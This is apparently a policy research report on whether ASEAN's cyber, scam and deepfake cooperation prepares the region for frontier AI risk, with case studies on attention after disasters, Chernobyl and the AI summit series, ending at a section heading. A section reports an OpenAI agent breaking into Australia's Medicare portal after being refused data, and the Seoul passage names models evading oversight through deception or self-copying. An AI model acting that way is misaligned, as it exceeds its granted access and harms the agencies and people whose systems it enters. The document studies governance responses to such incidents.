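ASEAN's members have run joint cyber security programmes for a decade. They also work together on scams and write common guides on AI, and in October 2025 their leaders declared an AI Safety Network. If cooperation on present harms builds capacity for frontier risk, there should be some sign of it here, such as cyber officials moving to AI safety or the new network using the regional CERT's channels. There is little sign of this so far. The AI work has developed alongside the cyber work but in separate bodies, and the network does not seem to have opened by early December 2026.

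### Ten years of cyber programmes

The *Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030*, which ASEAN (2026) published in April, gives the fullest account of the cyber work. It is the third in a series that grew out of a 2016 training programme. A council of national cyber officials, which works under the region's digital ministers, wrote it.

The previous strategy set 19 initiatives for 2021–2025. By June 2025 members had completed 17 and partly completed the other two. That is a much better rate than ASEAN managed on haze, but some of the initiatives required very little, and members had finished two of these before the ministers endorsed the strategy in January 2022. Leaders adopted a statement on digital transformation in October 2021, and in November members adopted a table of steps for following United Nations norms on how states should behave online.

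One of the two unfinished initiatives is a framework for coordinating the protection of critical systems, the computers behind essential services such as power and telecommunications. In mid-2025, members were still compiling an inventory of how each decides which systems are critical.

The regional CERT is the most substantial result. Its premises opened in October 2024. By the time ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, every member government and the ASEAN secretariat had joined its platform for sharing warnings, according to the meeting's joint statement (ASEAN, 2026). The CERT also hosts exercises and training. It is unclear how fully it operates, because the strategy describes it as fully established, while the ministers welcomed only "progress made towards the operationalisation". Neither document gives the number of warnings members have exchanged or names an attack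 the CERT helped to stop.

A Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials by July 2025, and one in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials in 69 programmes, an average of about 29 per programme. Some people may have attended both centres, and the totals don't show how many still work on cyber security.

Despite all this, ASEAN has no agreed way to respond to a cyber crisis that hits several members at once. The new strategy proposes studying whether one is feasible. It also suggests that members consider a common template for reporting incidents and set up contacts with companies to share information about threats. It lists all three as "potential initiatives", without deadlines or budgets.

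The company contacts probably matter most for frontier risk, because a developer can stop its own model and may be the first to know of an incident, as OpenAI was in Australia. So far, the members of the CERT's platform are governments and the ASEAN secretariat.

### AI in the cyber strategy

ASEAN's strategy mostly treats AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. It warns that AI can improve phishing and intrusion, and cites a survey in which half of Asia-Pacific respondents expected attackers to use AI to crack passwords or encryption. It also describes AI agents as a possible way for defenders to cope with large numbers of attacks.

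In a few places it goes further, noting that users can bypass the safeguards on generative AI and that defenders who rely on AI may take on new weaknesses. One passage warns that AI and quantum computing carry "monumental risks". Its proposed response on AI is a knowledge-sharing session for officials and companies.

The strategy does not discuss models that escape human control or help people make weapons, and it includes no plans to test what models can do. The only AI failure it names is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which came from a faulty update to security software that happened to use AI.

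An annex lists the AI Safety Network beside three of the strategy's goals: making products secure by design, assessing the risks of new technology, and improving coordination between ASEAN's own bodies. This is weak evidence that the cyber officials mean to work with the network, though supporters of the spillover view could cite it. The annex matches projects with goals very loosely. It also pairs a coding bootcamp with the goal on reporting software flaws, and a satellite internet project with the goal on assessing new technology. It gives neither the cyber council nor the CERT any task in the network.

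### Scams

Scams are the region's most pressing digital harm. The strategy cites losses of more than S$385 million in Singapore in the first half of 2024 and 79.5 billion baht in Thailand between 2022 and 2024. Some gangs hold trafficked people and force them to run the scams, so the problem involves border police and labour ministries as well as banks.

ASEAN's digital ministers have a working group on online scams. In January 2026 they welcomed a regional good-practice guide on scam calls and text messages for governments, telecommunications regulators and companies. Cooperation on scams has therefore spread to telephone networks, much as Haas's account of functional spillover would predict, without needing to involve frontier models.

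Police have moved faster by working outside ASEAN. FRONTIER+, launched in 2024 with Singapore in a leading role, is a network of anti-scam centres whose officers help each other trace and freeze stolen money. Singapore's police reported that forces in seven jurisdictions arrested more than 1,800 people and froze over 32,000 bank accounts during a month-long operation in spring 2025. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were the only ASEAN members to take part. The other four jurisdictions were Hong Kong, Macao, the Maldives and South Korea.

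FRONTIER+ shows that a few willing police forces can get results without waiting for a regional consensus. Governments could copy that design for frontier AI, but the network itself would be of little use because a warning about a dangerous model would need to reach different people in different organisations. The network's members know, for example, which bank employee can freeze an account at night.

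Work on scams brings officials into contact with companies that build advanced models. Under ASEAN's digital work plan with the United States, Meta helped organise a workshop on scams in Bangkok in August 2025, and Google led another in Singapore in September. Google also helped run a course on AI policy in Singapore that month, alongside a meeting of ASEAN's working group on AI. An official who met Google's staff at one of these events might find the right person faster in an emergency. But a company's fraud specialists and the people who test its frontier models probably work in different teams, and attending a workshop doesn't oblige a company to report anything.

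### Deepfakes and the Hanoi meeting

Countries in the region cooperate much less on deepfakes than on scams. A different group of ministers, those responsible for information, handled earlier work on false information and produced a guideline on how governments should respond to fake news.

The Grok affair gave ASEAN an unusually good opportunity to act together. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot only days before digital ministers from all member states met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Neither the ministers' joint statement nor ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) mentions Grok or deepfakes. The ministers did welcome regional guidelines on regulating digital platforms.

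Officials usually draft such texts well before a meeting, and the ministers may have discussed Grok in private. Even so, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines confronted the same company over the same harm within weeks but did not negotiate as a group. If ASEAN barely cooperates on deepfakes, that cooperation can't have prepared it for frontier risk or crowded out its work on frontier risk.

### From a guide to a safety network

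ASEAN's work on AI began with a guide to AI governance and ethics, which its digital ministers launched in February 2024. The guide is voluntary, so its effect depends on how closely governments follow it, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* notes. The guide also recommended a working group on AI, which members set up the next month. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, chairs the group. In January 2025 the ministers put the group in charge of coordinating all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, including those on safety, according to IMDA's page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*.

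The working group then expanded the guide to cover generative AI. The new version, also from January 2025, gives advice on six risks, including deepfakes. According to IMDA, it also "explores frontier and systemic risks" from highly advanced models. So within a year, a guide to ordinary uses of AI had led to a permanent group that had also written about frontier risk.

The expanded guide is the closest ASEAN's AI work has come to spillover, but it does not pass the test of use because it does not oblige any government to test a model or report an incident. In Schmitter's terms, it looks more like muddle-about, in which officials discuss more subjects without gaining authority over them.

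The interest in frontier risk may also have come from outside the region's work on present harms. Singapore led the writing of the first guide, chaired the group that wrote the second, and was active in global discussions of AI safety. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site, presents Singapore's role in the ASEAN group as a regional complement to the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety. If Singapore brought frontier risk to ASEAN because of its global work, the guide's advice on deepfakes did little to create that interest.

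Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, proposed the AI Safety Network. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), the digital ministers endorsed the project that January, and a Malaysian technology centre linked to the World Economic Forum then studied its feasibility. On 26 October, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration that opens by affirming a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

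According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the declaration allows the network to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary, nothing the network produces is binding, and it must respect national sovereignty. The declaration acknowledges risks including misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms. None of the network's functions would let it inspect a model or demand information from a developer.

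ASEAN's secretary-general has described the network's purpose more ambitiously. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) said in Shanghai in July that there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", and presented the network as part of the response. Taken literally, that is a very strict aim, and a voluntary network for sharing advice could do almost nothing to enforce it.

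The opening of the ASEAN AI Safety Network's headquarters has been delayed. In October 2025, Malaysia's digital minister promised that it would open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), the US-ASEAN Business Council expected Malaysia to present detailed arrangements to ASEAN's digital ministers in January 2026, including a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials.

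In January, the ministers endorsed the declaration that their leaders had already adopted, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Their joint statement commits them to making the network operational but records no decision on its staff, budget or council. In July, Kao said that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year". Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia seems to have announced an opening since then, and none of the announcements gives a budget or staff numbers.

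In January 2022, ministers endorsed the strategy that included the CERT, and all members were on the CERT's platform by May 2025, 40 months later. If the AI Safety Network takes as long from its declaration, it will be working around February 2029. It could be quicker because it doesn't need a secure technical platform, but members also have less experience with AI safety.

### Shared ministers and separate bodies

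Five ASEAN bodies now deal with cyber attacks, scams or AI under the digital ministers.

| Body | Main work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Security Action Council | Cyber policy and training | Starting its third strategy |
| Regional CERT | Sharing warnings, exercises | Members connected since May 2025 |
| Working Group on Anti-Online Scams | Scams by phone and internet | Active |
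| Working Group on AI Governance | AI policy, including safety | Active since March 2024 |
| AI Safety Network | Research, training and advice on AI safety | Declared, with no opening announced |

The ministers and their senior officials oversee all of this work, including both cyber security and AI safety, but at lower levels the two are separate. The Hanoi declaration covers the CERT in a paragraph with scams and data protection, and the AI Safety Network in another with the AI working group. It contains no request for the CERT and the network to work together.

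This is close to Schmitter's spill-around, but the cyber work may not have prompted it. Schmitter's test for functional spillover requires a recorded shortfall before the new body appears, such as an AI incident that the CERT could not handle. The network's public history includes no such shortfall. The network came out of Malaysia's plans for its year as chair, and Kao connects it to global calls for cooperation on AI safety.

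Each of the four parts of capacity could still carry over later. Technical skill has the best chance, since the two training centres already have classrooms, teachers and funding from Japan and Singapore. The cyber strategy calls for ASEAN's existing centres to teach international law, human rights, privacy and the handling of digital evidence. They could fairly cheaply add a course on evaluating AI models. Training people who can do the testing would take much longer, and the strategy already reports a shortage of AI security specialists.

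The trusted channels link national cyber agencies. Members could let the AI Safety Network post reports on the CERT's platform, but they have not announced any plan to do so. This would be a small but clear example of using an existing institution for a new risk. None of the five bodies has any legal powers over AI developers.

Work on AI, cyber security and scams shares funding more than it shares staff. A single ASEAN Digital Fund supports projects on many subjects, and its predecessor paid for a dialogue on AI between governments and companies. ASEAN's foreign partners also tend to combine subjects. *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes a single work plan for AI development and cyber training. The American plan includes AI, cyber security and scams, and ministers hoped for more work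 with South Korea on both AI safety and cyber security. A partner that already pays for cyber courses may therefore be the easiest source of money for courses on frontier AI.

The subjects also compete for shared funding. The ministers approved 17 projects for 2026 across their whole digital programme, and a project on scams can displace one on model testing. Officials' time is probably scarcer still. Besides the bodies in the table, the ministers have working groups on data and undersea cables and support creating another on telecommunications infrastructure. Singapore can send a specialist to each, but Laos or Timor-Leste may have to send the same few people to all of them or leave some seats empty. Lock-in in ASEAN is most plausible in this competition for officials' time, although nobody has published attendance records that would show it.

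Political attention in ASEAN goes more to economic growth than to any kind of risk. Kao said in July that the leaders planned to issue a declaration at their November summit on how AI could help small businesses grow. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes similar priorities for Singapore as the next chair. In the Hanoi declaration, three of the ten commitments mention scams and one mentions AI safety, along with AI infrastructure and practical uses of AI. If frontier risk is getting too little attention in ASEAN, enthusiasm for adopting AI seems a more likely cause than work on scams.

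### Whether the region should take on catastrophic risk

Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) make the most detailed case for regional work on frontier risk in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia. They argue that the United States, China and Europe are writing the rules for AI, and that Southeast Asia must influence those rules before they are settled. The region has over 700 million people, and more than 73% were online in 2024, so it would suffer from any failure of widely used models.

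Chua and colleagues want ASEAN to cooperate more on training, research and the management of catastrophic risk. They think members should make their rules compatible rather than identical, because members differ so much in wealth and expertise. They also want each government to deal with frontier risks at home. They list poor cyber security, poor data and a lack of capacity among the problems that hold back national management of AI risk, which gives the stepping-stone view a little support. If they are right about cyber security, the CERT and the training centres are doing some of the preparatory work for AI safety, even though they have no mandate for it.

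The evidence comes from six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025. Roundtables are a reasonable way to learn what specialists think the region needs, but they cannot show whether governments would act on the advice. AI Safety Asia, which promotes work on AI safety, organised the discussions, so the participants were probably more interested in frontier risk than most officials are.

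Critics of ASEAN's approach mostly object to its voluntary rules. Trajano (2025), in a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, accepts that countries with very different abilities can adapt voluntary guidance to their needs, but thinks ASEAN must start to consider binding law. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) predicts that without binding rules, members will have difficulty aligning their policies on risks such as AI-made disinformation.

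ASEAN can agree on binding rules when its members expect to profit from them. In November 2026, the members signed a digital economy agreement that includes cooperation on AI and that Kao had described as legally binding. It took several years to negotiate, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Each member can hope for more trade from that agreement. A treaty on frontier AI would offer members less, because the main developers are outside the region and would not be parties to it.

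That may be why the region's governments take their more ambitious ideas to other forums. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister told the United Nations that countries needed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new institution for AI (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Days earlier, another Singaporean minister had said that countries with different laws could still agree on how to evaluate AI and report incidents (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In November Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to work together on safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026).

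In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) reply that the region cannot leave the matter to the great powers. They argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing might help those two through a crisis but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. They have a point about response, because if a model disrupted banks in Jakarta and Manila, the CERT's platform could carry a warning between the two cities and the hotline would not.

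Hosting data centres gives ASEAN's members a source of influence over prevention that their working groups have hardly used. Investment in the region's data centres has passed $30 billion, according to the cyber strategy, and companies that train or run models there must obey local law. Host governments could require those companies to report serious incidents without a global treaty. In January 2026 the digital ministers adopted a regional guide, proposed by Malaysia, on making data centres sustainable. Adding safety conditions would be harder, because members compete for the investment and a developer could move to whichever country asked for least.

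## How long attention lasts after a crisis

Southeast Asia's digital ministers took 40 months after endorsing a regional CERT to connect every member, and few disasters stay in the news that long. Political attention is one of the four parts of capacity, but the others partly depend on it, because governments tend to grant money and legal powers while the public is alarmed. If the alarm is brief, governments have to rely heavily on what already exists when a crisis arrives.

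### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem but few other people care. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They grow discouraged or bored, and interest declines. In the last stage, public attention has moved to another problem. The old one still gets slightly more attention than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up when interest was high usually survive.

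Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and are dull to follow. Frontier risk fits the first two conditions well, since most people have not suffered from it and the companies that create it sell popular products. It fits the third less well, because an AI agent that escapes from a test makes a better news story than soil erosion. The public may therefore stay interested for longer.

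The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start such cycles. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland found that these events lead to less policy change when no organised group has proposals ready. Seismologists and engineers pressed for better building codes after American earthquakes, but hurricane policy had no comparable group of advocates for a long time.

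The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain that governments neglect most problems most of the time because their leaders have to take up subjects more or less one at a time. Agencies and committees can work on hundreds of subjects at once, but without the leaders, agencies make only small adjustments. Large changes mostly come when a subject reaches the leaders, and it rarely holds their attention for long. In American federal budgets, for example, most programmes change little in most years and a few change enormously.

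A CERT or an AI safety institute will therefore find it hard to get new powers once ministers lose interest, so its usefulness in a crisis depends mostly on what its existing mandate allows.

### Flood insurance

Attention is hard to measure directly, but insurance sales are a good substitute. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which doesn't go up after a home floods. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) used data on all of these policies over 18 years to compare communities before and after 643 flood disasters. The share of homeowners with flood insurance rose by up to 9% after a flood and then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect.

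The floods added little to what people could already have known, because flood maps were public and most communities had decades of records. Gallagher suggests that residents forget, or that they move away and newcomers consider only the floods they have lived through. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation. A ministry whose officials change posts every three years could lose its experience of a cyber crisis in the same way, even if no official forgets it.

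People also bought more insurance in unflooded communities that shared television stations with a flooded one. This effect was about a third as large and lasted six years. The effect didn't depend on how far away the flood was within the television market, or on whether the two communities had similar flood histories. International cooperation needs several governments to care at once, and those that only watch a disaster will probably care much less than the one it strikes.

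Political attention may not last nine years, since buying insurance takes only one decision by a household that could lose its home. Gallagher thinks that multi-year or automatically renewed policies would probably leave homeowners better off, because their coverage would continue after their alarm faded. A permanent budget similarly keeps a public agency funded after a crisis unless the government acts to cut it.

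### Disasters without reform

Even when a disaster gets attention, governments may not turn it into better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did more to reduce future risk. Under a United Nations framework, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and education. The researchers calculated how much 85 countries' scores changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared these changes with the number of disasters in the earlier period and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to what was normal for each country.

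Most countries reported some improvement in their policies, but those that had suffered unusually bad years reported no more improvement than the rest, and if anything slightly less. This result held under four different definitions of a normal year. Japan, which suffered the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the resulting Fukushima nuclear accident, reported no change. Chile also had far heavier economic losses than usual, but it reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

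Self-assessment is a weak measure, and a country that already had good policies may have had little room to improve on a five-point scale. However, Nohrstedt and colleagues found that differences in starting scores did not explain the result. Their data also leave out cooperation between countries, such as the Indian Ocean warning system that governments built after the 2004 tsunami. The study is evidence against the common assumption that a bad enough AI incident would make governments prepare for the next one, though it doesn't measure how fast attention fades.

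### Votes for relief

Elections may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 US counties. They looked at changes within each county so that permanent differences between counties would not distort the results. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

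From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness is estimated to have prevented about $15 of future damage.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters respond this way. People who receive relief money know they received it. A flood barrier protects a whole town, may not stop a flood until after the president who funded it has left office, and leaves voters to guess what would have happened without it. Tests of frontier models have the same drawbacks. If an evaluator persuades a company not to release a dangerous model, voters see nothing happen. Two governments that jointly funded the test must also share any credit.

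Unlike the experiments on worry, the spending figures also show one worry displacing another in a real budget. Federal spending to prepare for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. The government's focus on terrorism after September 2001 appears to explain the fall. These figures exclude grants to fire departments, most of which were to address terrorism. With those grants included, total spending rose to $3.55 per person.

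This is crowding out in the opposite direction from lock-in, because money moved from an old subject to a new one. It suggests that programmes on scams and deepfakes could lose funding if politicians suddenly became frightened of frontier risk.

Other researchers think voters are more open to preparation than this. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Bechtel that attributes opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its benefits rather than a lack of experience with disasters. A policy brief, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, argues that legislators underestimate public support for it. If these researchers are right, governments could build support for preparation by explaining its benefits, without waiting for a disaster. Healy and Malhotra's evidence has the considerable advantage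 of coming from real votes, but it ends in 2004.

### Money for pandemics

International health funding has also risen and fallen with alarm about outbreaks. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. About $1 billion of this was to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks over five years. By early 2018 the money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to scale back that work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress later made up part of the shortfall. COVID-19 appeared about five years after the 2014 vote.

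In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for the next pandemic would take an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. That year governments created a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, which raised about $2 billion in roughly its first two years. The fund was only one of several possible sources, but $2 billion was still a small sum so soon after a pandemic that had killed millions of people.

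Negotiations over new pandemic rules lasted longer than public interest in them. Members of the World Health Organization took about two years to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, finishing in June 2024. They took about 41 months to adopt a separate pandemic agreement, in May 2025, and left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, for a later annex. The agreement shows that talks can continue after attention fades if an organisation keeps convening them, but governments may then agree to less.

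### Chernobyl

Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The notification convention took effect a month later.

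The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, so governments did not need to create a new body or agree on where to meet. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. In the summer after Chernobyl, government experts drew on these to draft conventions on both subjects in less than four weeks. The guidelines had changed little on their own, but they gave negotiators a starting text once their leaders wanted a treaty.

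It helped that the Soviet Union, the country responsible, wanted a deal. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international early warning system in mid-May. The conventions also required fairly little of their members. They do not limit how a country builds or runs its reactors, and they let it decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, even though they had the same agency to host it. Members review each other's safety reports under that convention, but it contains no penalties.

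Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a standing body can help governments agree quickly on warnings and assistance, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to accept restraints quickly. The IAEA was also already responsible for nuclear energy, so its members did not have to extend its mandate to a new subject. The closest parallel in AI would be a body that already worked on frontier models. A CERT that faced a cyber attack by an AI model would be a looser parallel, and a working group on deepfakes would hardly be one.

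### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how much speed could matter. Suppose that attention halves every two months after a crisis. This half-life is an assumption for the sake of illustration and doesn't come from any study. The share of peak attention left after *t* months is then:

0.5^(*t*/2)

If attention halves every two months, about 0.02% (0.5^12) of its peak would be left after governments spend 24 months negotiating a treaty. About 35% (0.5^1.5) would be left if an existing body acted within three months, and about 18% after the five months that governments took after Chernobyl.

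The strongest case for spillover requires only that work on present harms leave behind an institution that can use the attention from a frontier incident before that attention fades. This case holds even if deepfakes and frontier models have little in common and years of cooperation do not make governments trust each other.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the half-life:

| Assumed half-life | Attention left after 3 months | Attention left after 24 months |
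|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 0.02% |
| 6 months | 71% | 6% |
| 12 months | 84% | 25% |
| 36 months | 94% | 63% |

If the effect of a crisis halved every 36 months, an eighth of it would remain after nine years, which is roughly what Gallagher found for flood insurance. At that rate, governments could negotiate for two years and still have most of the public attention the crisis drew. News coverage probably fades much faster than the concern of people whose own homes have flooded, but nobody has measured how fast attention to an AI incident fades.

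Attention may not fall to zero. If it settled at 5% of its peak, as Downs's last stage might suggest, negotiators would still have about that much after 24 months instead of 0.02%. New incidents could also revive it. If an equally alarming one occurred every six months, attention would never fall below an eighth of its peak, even with a two-month half-life.

Three months is optimistic for most existing bodies because it assumes they already have the power to act. A regional CERT that first had to get every member to agree to a wider mandate could easily take as long as a new treaty. It would be more useful for work it could start immediately, while ministers were still paying attention.

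### Australia after the Medicare breach

The OpenAI agent's recent breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how long news of an incident can take to reach the people who could respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs.

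OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and staff there first noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

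The news therefore took 92 days to reach the top of the government. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it told the Australian agency. The last nine days were the Australian government's own delay. Auditors had previously judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", and the agency had accepted their recommendations, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. A country with many cyber security institutions can still be slow to pass on a warning about an AI model.

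The breach only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It revealed a potential for worse harm, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, and OpenAI knew about it weeks before the public did. The emails show government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A developer that discovers an incident first has some control over when public attention begins.

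Once the breach was public, the government responded quickly. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations in late September, and that three other government systems might be affected. On 10 November, about seven weeks later, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review and accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

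Existing agencies made that speed possible. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department ran the review with the cyber security coordinator, the country's signals intelligence agency, Services Australia, the Office of AI and the AI Safety Institute. One recommendation covers reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. Officials responding to a network intrusion therefore made a recommendation about a wider frontier risk, and that kind of step beyond network defence would count as spillover. But this happened within one country, which already had an AI safety institute and did not need any other government's consent.

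The recommendation is also weaker than the prime minister's announcement. It asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, while Albanese has promised to require it in a bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents. As after Chernobyl, a duty to notify may be fairly easy to agree on because the parties it would bind support it. Penalties and independent testing are likely to meet more resistance.

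Australia might have passed a similar law without the breach. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) was already reporting on 25 September that AI laws starting in 2027 might include a duty to report breaches. Information Age describes the incident as giving the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests the government was already interested.

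A new law will also need people who can enforce it. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. A few weeks of attention can lead politicians to promise a regulator, but training its staff takes much longer.

Governments have done much less together, although agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into systems outside Australia. The EU questioned both companies and Singapore called for common rules, but by early December governments had not adopted an international duty to report AI incidents. To match the pace after Chernobyl, they would have to adopt one by late February 2027, counting from the public disclosure in September. They have no AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that could host the talks and provide incident guidelines for its members to turn into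 a treaty.

It is too early to measure how quickly attention to the 2026 incidents is fading. By early December, only about ten weeks had passed since the disclosure of the Medicare breach, and new events had kept the subject in the news. In October, for example, the government took several websites down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The release of the emails in late November brought the breach itself back into the news.

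If attention halved every two months without any new incidents, about 22% of its peak would remain at the start of February 2027 and less than 1% at the end of that year. The date the bill reached parliament would then matter a great deal. Researchers could test this by tracking how often parliament and the press mention the breach, and by checking whether the bill's reporting deadlines and penalties survive until it becomes law. They could also look at the AI Safety Institute's budget for 2028, when the breach will no longer be news.

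## AI summits and safety institutes since 2023

ASEAN and the EU began with ordinary uses of AI and turned to frontier models later, if at all. By contrast, Britain called the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and later hosts added jobs, energy, access to computing and investment. As supporters of a broad agenda would expect, the additions attracted governments that would not have come for frontier risk alone, but the declaration from the fourth summit does not mention frontier risk.

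### Four declarations

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers present harms as well as catastrophic risks. The signatories called bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important" issues in a paragraph that comes before the discussion of frontier AI.

At Seoul six months later, ministers were more specific about frontier risks. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, which describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit,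 in Paris. They named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. People from over 100 countries attended the summit, and the statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain refused partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

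| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic risk in the text | Present harms in the text | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Britain's AI Safety Institute, an international scientific report, further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade oversight | Privacy and other harms, in general terms | Plan for a network of institutes, safety commitments from 16 companies |
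| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India, without the US and Britain | None | False information, jobs, energy use | A fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | None | Energy use | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, training and examples |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The closest passage recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of industry-led voluntary measures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

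*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists as signatories 26 of the 28 countries that were at Bletchley (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing) and 61 others. The declaration widened participation and brought the United States and Britain back. But the newcomers endorsed a text about spreading the benefits of AI, so their signatures do not show that they take frontier risk seriously or would support anyone who wanted to act on it.

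### Why the risks dropped out

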